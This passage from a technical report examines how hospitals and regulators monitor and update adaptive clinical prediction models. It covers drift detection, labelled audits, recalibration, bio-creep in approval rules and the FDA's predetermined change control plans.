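*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a related test on forecasting models that do receive labels. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 correct answers. In simulations where nothing was wrong, the test should have raised a false alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It did so in 2 or 3 runs when each forecast had its own data, but in 58 or 59 when the data overlapped.

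They also introduced a lasting change into real data. A detector that used a frozen model's errors flagged the change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, while one that used the adapting model's errors never did. This was partly because the adapting model had successfully adjusted to the change. But when feedback was realistically delayed, the adapting model was less accurate overall than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons. These results further support keeping a frozen copy as a reference.

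### Testing for a change in entropy

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use a sequential test to guide adaptation. Their software records the entropy of the original model's predictions on source cases, then ranks each new prediction against them. If nothing has changed, the ranks $r$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The software bets against this by multiplying an imaginary stake by

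$$1 + b\,(r - 0.5)$$

for each case, where $b$ sets the size and direction of the bet. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, by a result called Ville's inequality. If every new case had a rank of 0.7 and $b$ were 1, the stake would grow by 20% each time and pass that level after 17 cases.

The software then adjusts the model's normalisation layers to bring its entropies back towards those on the source data. When the software places no bet, $b$ is zero and the target equals the model's current entropy, so the model doesn't change. Tent, by contrast, constantly pushes the model towards greater confidence.

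However, as Schirmer and colleagues point out, a change in entropy may not mean a loss of accuracy. If a hospital starts to receive harder cases, a good model should become less certain, and restoring its old confidence would hide a justified warning. A model could also become wrong much more often while its entropies stay the same.

### Medical uses and a small number of labels

Sequential monitoring has been easier to apply to clinical data when outcomes are available, as in Feng and colleagues' work on nausea after surgery. For adaptation without labels, *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (2026) draws on research into quality checks for medical images. Its method checks each case separately to determine whether to use the adapted prediction, then restores the original model before the next case. Errors can't build up from one patient to the next, so there is no gradual decline for an alarm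 to detect. But each check still relies on a substitute for the correct answer.

A hospital that can label a few cases has a safer option. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a model label most cases and use a few true labels to correct its mistakes:

$$\text{estimated error} = A_{\text{unlabelled}} + (E_{\text{labelled}} - A_{\text{labelled}}).$$

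$A$ is the apparent error rate, judged by the model's labels, and $E$ is the true one. If the apparent error is 12% on unlabelled cases and 10% on labelled ones, and the true error on the labelled ones is 18%, the estimate is 12% + (18% − 10%) = 20%. This estimate is correct on average, however poor the model's labels are, so the guarantee against false alarms doesn't depend on Schirmer and colleagues' assumption.

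Zhang and colleagues tested the method on photographs that gradually became noisier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true error passed the limit at step 600. Their alarm went off at about step 760, and an alarm that used only the labelled images went off at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free alarm never went off, but they designed it for models that change, and the model in this test was fixed.

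By step 760 the software had used 760 labels and 11,400 unlabelled images. The unlabelled images saved only about 40 labels, so most of the alarm's value came from the labelled ones. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a language model that answered medical and other questions. Its error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with unlabelled questions and step 530 without them.

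The labelled cases must be a random sample of the new ones. If doctors confirm only the diagnoses that the model flags, the correction will miss the same errors that the hospital's ordinary records miss.

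## Alternatives: fixed models and updates tested on labelled cases

A hospital can keep a model fixed, or update it only after the new version passes a test on labelled cases, instead of letting it adapt by itself. A fixed model can't collapse, but it can go out of date, and the faster it does, the more often the hospital needs new labels and new versions.

### How fixed models age

In the nine-year study *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and applied them, unchanged, to records up to 2012. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the models kept ranking patients about equally well, with an AUC of roughly 0.75. But the share of patients who developed acute kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the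 models increasingly overestimated risk. Since the researchers used past records, doctors' reactions to the predictions can't explain the drift. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which used the same hospital system, found that random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regression models.

EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, lost accuracy much faster. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, it predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred. The formula never changed, so its average prediction rose because patients' recorded features shifted towards higher risk. Monitoring only the scores would have suggested that mortality was rising while it was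 actually falling.

The performance of newer models also declines over time. Guan and colleagues describe a study that tracked four machine-learning models that predict death in hospital, using 1.83 million Maryland discharge records from 2016 to 2018. The models stayed useful for more than a year, but their performance gradually fell. Another study found strong evidence that five machine-learning models for UK heart surgery got worse between 2012 and 2019.

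### Comparing ways to update

The smallest useful update is recalibration, which leaves the model alone and adjusts only its final probabilities. If $p$ is the model's estimate, the new estimate $p'$ comes from

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Changing $a$ multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, and changing $b$ spreads the estimates out or pulls them together. At the end of the EuroSCORE period, multiplying all odds by about 0.35 would have roughly corrected the average estimate. An estimated risk of 20% would have become 8%. The other extreme is to refit every number in the model.

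Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared these policies on 10,948 US lung transplants from 2010 to 2015. Their model, fitted to transplants from 2007 to 2009, predicted death within a year. That death rate fell from 17.8% in the earlier period to 13.2% in the later one.

| Policy | Brier score (lower is better) | AUC | Calibration slope (ideal: 1) |
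|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Adjust $a$ every quarter | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Adjust $a$ and $b$ every quarter | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Refit every quarter on the latest quarter | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refit every quarter on the latest eight quarters | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Recalibration gave a modest improvement. Refitting on a single quarter ruined the model's calibration, giving a slope of 0.02, which means that large differences in predicted risk between patients corresponded to tiny real differences. Each quarter contained only about 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 parameters. With eight quarters of data, refitting did about as well as recalibration.

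These results make quarterly updating look better than it is in one respect. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model on each quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but a hospital has to wait a year to learn which patients survived that long. In practice, every update would have to use patients from at least a year earlier.

Updating a model that doesn't need it can make it slightly worse. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method left the model slightly less well calibrated than not updating it. When the event rate changed, the fixed model's average prediction moved further from the truth at each step. It therefore makes sense to update when something has changed, and Davis and colleagues recommend updating in response to periods of rapid drift as well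 as on a regular schedule.

Measured error can trigger an update. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes software that checked its predictions for COVID-19 patients after every 500 new cases, using the latest 2,000. It updated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. All the updating methods reduced that gap by about 10 points compared with the original model, and adjusting $a$ alone was almost as good as adjusting both numbers.

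Subasri and colleagues instead used their label-free drift detector to trigger retraining. They simulated deployment at the seven Toronto hospitals from March 2019 to August 2020, each day comparing patients from the latest 14 days with the source data. Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings were an update interval of 120 days and training data from the previous 60 days. Training for longer at each update made the model forget earlier patterns. Using all patients worked better than using only those the model had flagged or had classified correctly.

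The reported AUC gain of 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic is hard to believe. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or lower, but in the same study the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the main groups of diseases. It is more credible that performance improved than that it improved by this much. The retraining still needed labels, and a hospital would also need regular checks against labels because a drift detector can miss a concept shift.

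### How many labels an audit needs

In a labelled audit, experts label a sample of recent cases without seeing the model's answers, and staff then compare the two. Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 139.$$

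If 1% of patients have the disease, experts have to label about 13,900 randomly chosen patients to find the 139 ill patients needed to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. A department that reads 200 scans a day would take about ten weeks to collect that many. A margin of 10 points requires 35 ill patients, or 3,500 labels, while a margin of 2 points requires 865 ill patients, or 86,500 labels. Specificity takes far fewer labels to check because almost all patients are healthy.

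Most of these labels go to patients the model correctly classifies as healthy. A hospital can save effort by sampling according to the model's score. Suppose the 13,900 patients divide as follows.

| Group | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 813 | 125 |
| Cleared, with a score near the threshold | 1,390 | 12 |
| Cleared, with a low score | 11,697 | 2 |

Experts could label everyone in the first two groups and a random quarter of the third, counting each ill patient in that quarter as four. This takes about 5,100 labels instead of 13,900, and the margin grows only from 5.0 to 5.9 points. Labelling a random tenth of the third group instead reduces the total to about 3,400 labels but widens the margin to 7.3 points.

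The audit should still sample the third group, the patients with low scores, in case the model stops working. Leaving them out would take 2,203 labels and give a sensitivity of 125 out of 137, or 91%, which is close to the truth while the model works. But if the model drifts and gives low scores to 30 ill patients it used to flag, its true sensitivity falls to 95 out of 139, or 68%, and an audit without the low-score group would give 95 out of 107, or 89%. An audit that includes a random quarter of that group gives the right answer on average, though its margin of error widens to about 12 points. Targeted sampling therefore saves the most labels while the model works.

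Labels from confirmed cases in the pathology archive cost even less, but most of these cases come from patients the model flagged, so testing on them would overestimate its sensitivity.

Dolin and colleagues suggest active learning, in which software chooses the cases that are most informative to label, such as those on which several models disagree. This is a good way to look for faults, but the chosen cases are unusually difficult, so their error rate is a poor guide to the model's overall accuracy unless analysts correct for how the software chose them. The software may also miss cases that all the models get wrong with confidence.

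### Monitoring with formal tests

Dolin and colleagues proposed in 2025 that every clinical prediction model should undergo formal statistical tests after deployment, with stated error rates, instead of occasional manual checks. Staff would first test whether the patient population, or the link between patients' features and the correct answers, had changed. If so, they would test whether the model had become less accurate, look for the patients most affected, and collect labels from that group to recalibrate the model.

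The main performance test compares two hypotheses:

$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \leq \tau, \qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau,$$

where $M_0$ is the model's performance before deployment, $M_1$ is its current performance and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable loss. A variant compares $M_1$ with a fixed minimum. A further test checks whether errors have moved from one kind of patient to another, which can happen while the average stays the same.

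Passing the main test is weak evidence of sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues describe the test as useful for demonstrating it. The test treats performance as acceptable unless the data show otherwise, so a small audit is easy to pass. Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 85% and the audit includes 139 ill patients. At the usual 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm if the model finds 110 of them or fewer. A model whose true sensitivity has fallen to 80% would trigger it only about 43% of the time.

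A hospital could reverse the test and require evidence that sensitivity is above 85%, which means the model would have to find at least 126 of the 139. A model still at its original sensitivity of 90% would fail slightly more than half the time. Only a larger audit reduces both kinds of mistake, but it needs more labels, and Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of labels as an open problem for every stage of their proposal. Their tests also treat the cases within each period as independent. A hospital that tests many features and patient groups at once has to correct for the extra false alarms.

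They also consider continual learning, in which software updates the model as cases arrive, and conclude that it can't replace formal tests. The best methods need frequent labels to avoid forgetting. Constant changes to the model also make it hard to reproduce a result or trace a fault, and without an external test the updates can follow random fluctuations and lower accuracy unnoticed. But once a test has detected drift, they accept continual learning as one possible response, alongside retraining and recalibration.

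### Testing an update before release

In controlled updating, developers prepare a new version of a model while the old one stays in clinical use. The new version replaces the old one only after it passes several checks.

The first check uses a sequestered test set, meaning labelled cases that the developers never see. If they could test as many versions as they liked on the same cases, the best score would be partly luck. Suppose they test 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on the same 139 ill patients. If the versions made independent errors, the best would appear to have a sensitivity of about 95%. Similar versions share many errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would still grow with each version tested.

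Test sets also become outdated. AEGIS, the retraining prototype, tested every version on the same held-out patients, which makes the versions comparable but can't reveal a problem with a scanner installed later. A hospital therefore needs an old test set, to check that the new version still works under earlier conditions, and a recent one, to check that it works under current conditions.

The next check is a silent trial, in which the new version runs on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its answers. The trial can reveal practical faults that a stored test set would not, such as missing inputs or an unexpected image format. To compare the new version with the current one, experts need to label only the cases where the two disagree, because matching answers are either both right or both wrong.

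Suppose the two versions disagree on 400 of 10,000 patients, about 100 of whom are ill.

| Patients on whom the versions disagree | New version right | Old version right |
|---|---|---|
| Ill (20) | 12 | 8 |
| Healthy (380) | 240 | 140 |

With 400 labels instead of 10,000, the hospital learns that the new version classifies 104 more patients correctly than the old one. The improvement in specificity, about one percentage point, is much too large to be chance. The gain in sensitivity, about four points, comes from a split of 12 to 8, which could easily be chance. The hospital still doesn't know how good either version is, because it hasn't looked for patients whom both versions missed.

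Rollback, the last safeguard, means returning to an earlier frozen version if the new one does badly after release. Staff have to store the old version's parameters, thresholds and image processing, and record which version produced each result so that they can recheck the patients affected. But if a hospital released the new version because of a new scanner, the old one may do even worse on that scanner's images, and staff may have to switch the software off.

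The same checks could make adaptation without labels much less risky. A hospital could let a copy of the model adapt to its unlabelled cases, freeze the result and test it on a labelled sample before anyone relied on it. The tumour classifier's adapted version at hospital 4 would probably have passed such a test, and the collapsed version at hospital 5 would have failed it. However, the model would no longer respond immediately to new conditions, as it does with test-time adaptation, and each new round of adaptation would need a new test.

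### Small losses that add up

A release test usually tolerates a small loss, because no sample is large enough to prove that two versions are equally good. If each new version only has to come within a margin $m$ of the last one, the permitted losses accumulate. Starting from a sensitivity of $s_0$, the lowest sensitivity that $n$ updates can reach is

$$s_n = s_0 - n\,m.$$

If developers compare each version only with its predecessor and allow a loss of up to 2 points, ten updates can lower sensitivity from 90% to 70%. If they compared every version with the original, the lowest allowed sensitivity would stay at 88%. With Fibresolve's margin of 10 points, a plan that compared each version only with its predecessor would permit a loss of 30 points in three updates. These are worst cases, since a strict test rejects most versions that lose the full margin.

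Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which can occur when each new drug only has to be shown to be not much worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A new version could lose up to 5 points of sensitivity or specificity if it improved on the other measure. Each candidate lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losing measure alternating, so every two updates left the model 1.25 points worse on both. A manufacturer could produce such versions in good faith, for example by simplifying the model or dropping an expensive input.

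When the test compared each candidate only with the last approved version, it let through about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Feng and colleagues also tested other rules and other kinds of candidate.

| Final sensitivity under each approval rule | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Candidates learn from a growing dataset |
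|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Model becomes useless | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

Comparing each new version with the original prevents bio-creep in the first column but fails in the second, because once a model has improved, a later version can lose most of the improvement and still pass. The rule in the last row did well in all three simulations, but it delays updates. In the third simulation, average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% under this rule and 92.2% when every version went straight into use. Never updating did worst there, but the original model had learned from only about 20 patients, so the gap is much larger than a hospital should expect.

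The rule in the last row also limits the total number of mistakes. Every test has some chance of approving a bad version, so Feng and colleagues cap the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps and make the individual tests strict enough to stay within that limit. They concede that no automatic rule can keep errors low indefinitely without blocking many good updates. They suggest, as one solution, having experts review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

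Their guarantee assumes that patients stay broadly the same, but hospitals need updates least when that is true. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing over time, the rule approved versions that looked good only briefly. Final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a fixed model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops approval rules for changing populations. All of these rules need labels from a representative sample of current patients.

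### The dispute over locking

Locking a model prevents bio-creep and collapse, but Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argue in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* that regulators who concentrate on whether a model is locked or adaptive miss the main risks. The risks they name are concept drift, covariate shift and model instability, which can make a model go wrong even if nobody has changed it. They want regulators, manufacturers and users to continuously monitor how a system performs in each setting. EuroSCORE supports their argument, since its predictions became less accurate even though its formula stayed the same.

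Their argument shows that both kinds of model need monitoring, not that adaptation is safe. What staff can learn from monitoring depends on labels. They can combine several months of labels for a locked model because the labels all describe the same version, but if a model changes after every batch, they may never have enough labels to judge any single version.

Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, object that the debate has focused on change over time and neglected differences between hospitals. If each hospital's copy learns from local patients, the copies diverge until the same scan gets different results at different hospitals. Regulators would then have to monitor every copy. More copies also make it more likely that one will fail badly and discredit the rest. If each copy had an independent 1%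 chance of failing badly in a given year, the chance of at least one such failure among 100 hospitals would be 63%.

Hatherley and Sparrow also worry about the doctors who use such a system. Doctors have to decide how much weight to give a model's answer, and patients can suffer if they give it too much or too little. Experience with last year's version, or with the copy at another hospital, may be a poor guide to the current one. Hatherley and Sparrow acknowledge that doctors already cope with new tests and with equipment that differs between hospitals, but they expect adaptive models to change faster than people can adjust. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the difficulty of understanding how an update has changed a model. Controlled updating helps because a manufacturer can describe a numbered release and its test results to doctors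 much more easily than thousands of small automatic changes.

Consent becomes harder when the software helps deliver treatment, as in robotic surgery. A patient who returns for a second procedure, or moves to another hospital, may face different risks even though the system is nominally the same. Hatherley and Sparrow doubt that manufacturers could always tell patients the risks of the version that will treat them.

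Federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model together without pooling patient records, is one way to prevent the copies from diverging. Some hospitals can't afford the computing equipment and consistent data formats it requires. It can also produce a model that suits the largest group of patients and serves others poorly. Letting each copy adapt could help a hospital whose patients were rare in the source data, but some copies may stop improving while others get better. Hatherley and Sparrow therefore see a trade-off between fairness across hospitals and the best care for particular groups.

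The Toronto study gives a small example of this conflict. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by 0.04 over the original models at both academic and community hospitals. But community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from a model trained only on community hospitals, and adding more community data to the training made the model steadily worse at academic hospitals.

Locking a model doesn't prevent unequal care either. Even before it adapted, the tumour classifier was much more skewed at hospital 5 than at hospital 4. Locking it would have guaranteed both hospitals the same software, but not the same accuracy. A single audit of 13,900 patients across 100 hospitals would measure a shared model's average sensitivity well, but it would include only one or two ill patients from each hospital, far too few to identify a hospital where the model was failing.

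## United States rules on locked and adaptive devices

The US system for medical devices suits locked models best. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. For most AI devices, the manufacturer submits a 510(k) notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. Manufacturers can submit a De Novo request for new types of device with low or moderate risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

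By default, a manufacturer has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In a department that reads 200 scans a day, a model that adapts after every 32 images changes about six times a day, which is too often for a manufacturer to file an application for each change.

### From the 2019 discussion paper to the current guidance

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed to get around this problem by reviewing a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under it, a manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change that follows its authorised plan. The FDA can attach conditions, such as performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as the plan intended.

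Section 515C applies to all kinds of device, including those without software. In a presentation for the FDA, *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, Paulsen (2024) described the section as "self-executing", meaning manufacturers could submit plans without waiting for guidance. The FDA authorised the first plan for an AI device in the third quarter of 2023, more than a year before it finalised its guidance.

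The section also requires a competitor that uses a device with a plan as its predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised before any planned changes. A changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024. It reissued the document under the same title in August 2025 (FDA, 2025). The agency's summary of the reissued version describes the same three-part plan and the same three application routes. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) also mention a decision flowchart and example scenarios, but the 2024 version already had these. The reissue therefore appears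 to revise details rather than change policy. New quality-system rules based on the international standard ISO 13485 took effect in February 2026. These are a more definite change, although the FDA considers them substantially similar to the old rules.

The guidance makes recommendations, and a plan is optional. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer must follow it. Deviating from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

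### What a plan contains

A PCCP has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one. The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. They have to keep the device within its intended use. The agency gives three examples of suitable changes:

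- better measured performance after retraining on new data from the same population and the same type of signal;
- new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner;
- use in a particular group of patients, after retraining on a larger dataset from that group.

The modification protocol has four parts of its own.

| Part of the protocol | What the manufacturer sets out |
|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect new cases, establish the reference standard and keep test data away from developers |
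| Retraining | Which parts of the model can change, and what triggers retraining, such as observed drift |
| Performance evaluation | The measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests for each change |
| Update procedures | How it will release the new version, inform users and monitor performance |

In its 2025 webinar, the FDA illustrated the process with a hypothetical device that highlights possible cancers in images taken with a special drug. The plan allowed retraining to speed up detection, as long as sensitivity and specificity stayed above a preset level. A retrained version processed images 20% faster and its performance was statistically equivalent to the original's, so the manufacturer could release it without a new application. Using the software with a different dose of the drug required a new application because the plan didn't cover that change.

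The example matters for adaptive models because the FDA authorised the plan before anyone knew the retrained model's parameters. The agency had reviewed a method for changing the model and a test of the result.

### Automatic, local and global updates

The guidance covers changes that people make and automatic changes, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". Continuous learning is defined by who or what implements the change, so it includes both automatic retraining on labelled cases and adaptation without labels. Updates can range in frequency from once a year or less often to continuous adaptation during use.

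However, the agency says only that it "will consider" plans for automatic updates, which it regards as more complex. It will weigh each device's benefits and risks and draw on its experience with earlier plans. It suggests that manufacturers set limits, or guardrails, on what the software can change, and discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

Paulsen listed what the FDA would probably look at in a plan for an adaptive algorithm: how specific the changes can be, what guardrails limit them, how the manufacturer will monitor performance over time and across sites, how users will learn about automatic changes, and when the manufacturer must report that the device isn't working as planned. Without labels, manufacturers may find it hardest to be specific about the changes. They can specify the rule that entropy minimisation follows, but the resulting model depends on which patients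 come in.

The manufacturer also has to state in the plan whether changes are global or local. A global change is the same on every copy of the device, while a local change differs between hospitals or patients. For example, the mammography software that fits a separate score curve to each scanner makes local changes. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling should describe any modifications specific to the user's site.

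Local changes require much more testing than global ones. A global update needs only one audit of 13,900 patients. If 100 hospitals each had their own version, an audit of that size at each one would take 1.39 million labels, and every later update would need new tests.

Frequent changes also complicate record-keeping. A device that carries a unique identifier on its label needs a new identifier for each new version. If each update counts as a version, a model that changes six times a day would have more than 2,000 versions a year at a single hospital.

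### Testing a model that updates on every batch

Under the FDA's guidance, a model could learn from unlabelled cases and still comply, provided that the manufacturer uses labelled cases to test whether it has improved. Manufacturers may use the reference standard in training, tuning, testing or all three. The FDA defines that standard as the most suitable one for establishing each patient's true condition, and manufacturers have to justify their choice.

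Pseudo-labels, which are a model's own answers, can't serve as the reference standard for testing that model. The FDA asks manufacturers whether the errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. With pseudo-labels, the two sets of errors are identical, so the model's measured accuracy is 100% however often it is wrong. Label-free estimates of accuracy are less circular, but they are better suited to triggering a labelled test than to replacing one.

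Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the model. The FDA also asks how they will avoid learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly. Schirmer and colleagues' alarm uses stored labelled cases to set its threshold after every update, so those cases couldn't also serve as the sequestered test set. Testing every update also gives unacceptable models many chances to pass. If all 2,300 updates in a year produced an unacceptable model, and each had a 5% chance of passing, about 115 of them would reach patients.

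Test data must also reflect current conditions in the clinic. The agency asks how newer cases will supplement or replace older ones, and whether the data come from the systems and settings the device will work with. A model that has adapted to a new scanner therefore needs to be tested on labelled images from that scanner.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version. Comparison with the original limits bio-creep, but it is a weak test if the original performs badly on current cases. At hospital 5, the unadapted tumour classifier found at most 30% of tumour patches, so an adapted version that found 35% could beat it and still miss most of them. The acceptance criteria therefore also need a fixed minimum level of performance.

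Finally, the manufacturer must state that it will record, but not implement, any change with a test failure that can't be resolved. Tent and similar methods use their new parameters on the next batch, before anyone could run a labelled test. If each update counts as a separate modification, ordinary test-time adaptation can't meet this requirement, though three other designs might.

The most direct approach is to freeze a copy of the adapted model and test it on labelled cases before release. This fits the protocol well because each release is a specific version with its own test results.

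Another design keeps automatic changes within a range that the manufacturer has tested in advance. Suppose the software can only add a number $a$ to the log-odds of every prediction:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + a, \qquad -A \leq a \leq A.$$

Raising $a$ can turn negative answers into positive ones but never the reverse, so sensitivity can only rise or stay the same, and specificity can only fall or stay the same. On any given set of patients,

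$$\text{sensitivity}(a) \geq \text{sensitivity}(-A), \qquad \text{specificity}(a) \geq \text{specificity}(A).$$

If sensitivity is acceptable at the lower limit and specificity at the upper one, both are acceptable at every setting in between. With $A = 0.5$, the software could move a predicted risk of 20% to anywhere between 13% and 29%. It could adjust after every batch but never leave the tested range, so small losses couldn't add up beyond it.

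This guardrail holds only for the kinds of patients and images in the test. It also limits what adaptation can achieve, because adding the same number to every patient's log-odds doesn't change how the model ranks patients. The same shortcut doesn't work for thousands of network parameters, because a model can do worse at an intermediate setting than at either end of the range.

The remaining design restores the original model after each case, as the method in *Should This Case Be Adapted?* does. Such a model is locked by the usual definition because, apart from any deliberate randomness, the same scan always gets the same answer, even though the model adapts to each scan. A manufacturer could test the whole procedure as a single fixed device and might not need a PCCP for the adaptation, though it would be wise to confirm this with the FDA. The test would have to report results for each hospital,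 because an average across hospitals can hide severe failure at one of them. Methods that adapt to a whole batch aren't locked in this sense, since each patient's answer depends on the other patients in the batch.

### How manufacturers have used plans

Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 of 794 AI devices had a plan, also checked how many of the 43 publicly reported each of four elements, according to Eglovitch:

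| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

About 12 plans didn't report all four elements. The missing ones may be in the confidential applications, since the FDA lets manufacturers leave trade secrets out of public documents. But a hospital considering buying such a device can't see how the manufacturer will test changes to it. Of the public plans for notifying users, 70% relied on changes to labelling or instructions, 33% on messages in the software and 30% on direct correspondence. A radiologist who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss an update.

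Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers have not yet been identified. One may be the initial effort, since FDA staff explained in the webinar that a manufacturer with a device already on the market has to file a new application to add a plan. If the agency and the manufacturer can't agree on a plan during review, the FDA may authorise the device after the manufacturer withdraws the plan. A company that expects few updates, or wants a quick decision, may therefore see little reason to include one.

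Eglovitch's account of the study doesn't give the number of plans that cover automatic updates. The published summaries might not be enough to determine it, because a phrase such as "retraining on new data" could describe engineers who prepare an annual release or software that retrains itself overnight. The FDA asks manufacturers to distinguish the two in the plan, so it could make the number available by publishing that detail for each device.

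### Monitoring after release

Adverse-event reports rarely reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, but the FDA can require more than these reports for a particular type of device. Paulsen's example is Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses health records and laboratory results to estimate whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. When the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, it required all devices of that type to have a plan for managing performance after release. For devices with a PCCP, the FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and effectiveness as they make changes, and notes that monitoring may differ for automatic and local updates.

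The agency has been slower to settle how manufacturers should measure performance in general. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle, and on 30 September 2025 it asked for public comments on measuring their performance in real use. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices*, the topics included performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources and what should trigger a reassessment. These are the right questions for models that adapt without labels, but a request for comments doesn't oblige manufacturers to do anything.

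A year later the FDA still hadn't finalised the life-cycle guidance. NSF's *FDA's roadmap for guidance documents 2026* (2025) records that the agency had put it on a second-tier list for fiscal 2026, to be published if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA moved the guidance to the top tier for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, along with a planned draft guidance on generative AI.

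The FDA (2026) had already published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August, which covered monitoring after release among other topics. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions for the public and points out that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* explains the paper's idea that manufacturers may have to monitor the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which they build a device. This is also relevant to locked models, because if another company supplies and updates the foundation model, the device can change even though its manufacturer has changed nothing.

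Congress ordered the FDA to report, within 90 days of the passage of its fiscal 2026 budget, on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor the performance and safety of AI devices after deployment. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people want the agency to have new powers, while others consider its existing ones flexible enough. Meanwhile, the FDA has relaxed its approach to some software that supports clinical decisions. Software outside its oversight doesn't need a PCCP, so the agency wouldn't review how such a model changes.

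Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. These centres have the patient records and specialists to test an adaptive model on their own labelled cases, while a manufacturer would have to obtain such cases from each hospital. But the same staff might then build the model, label its test cases and decide whether it passes, so a separate framework would need a way to keep the test independent.

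## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and other countries

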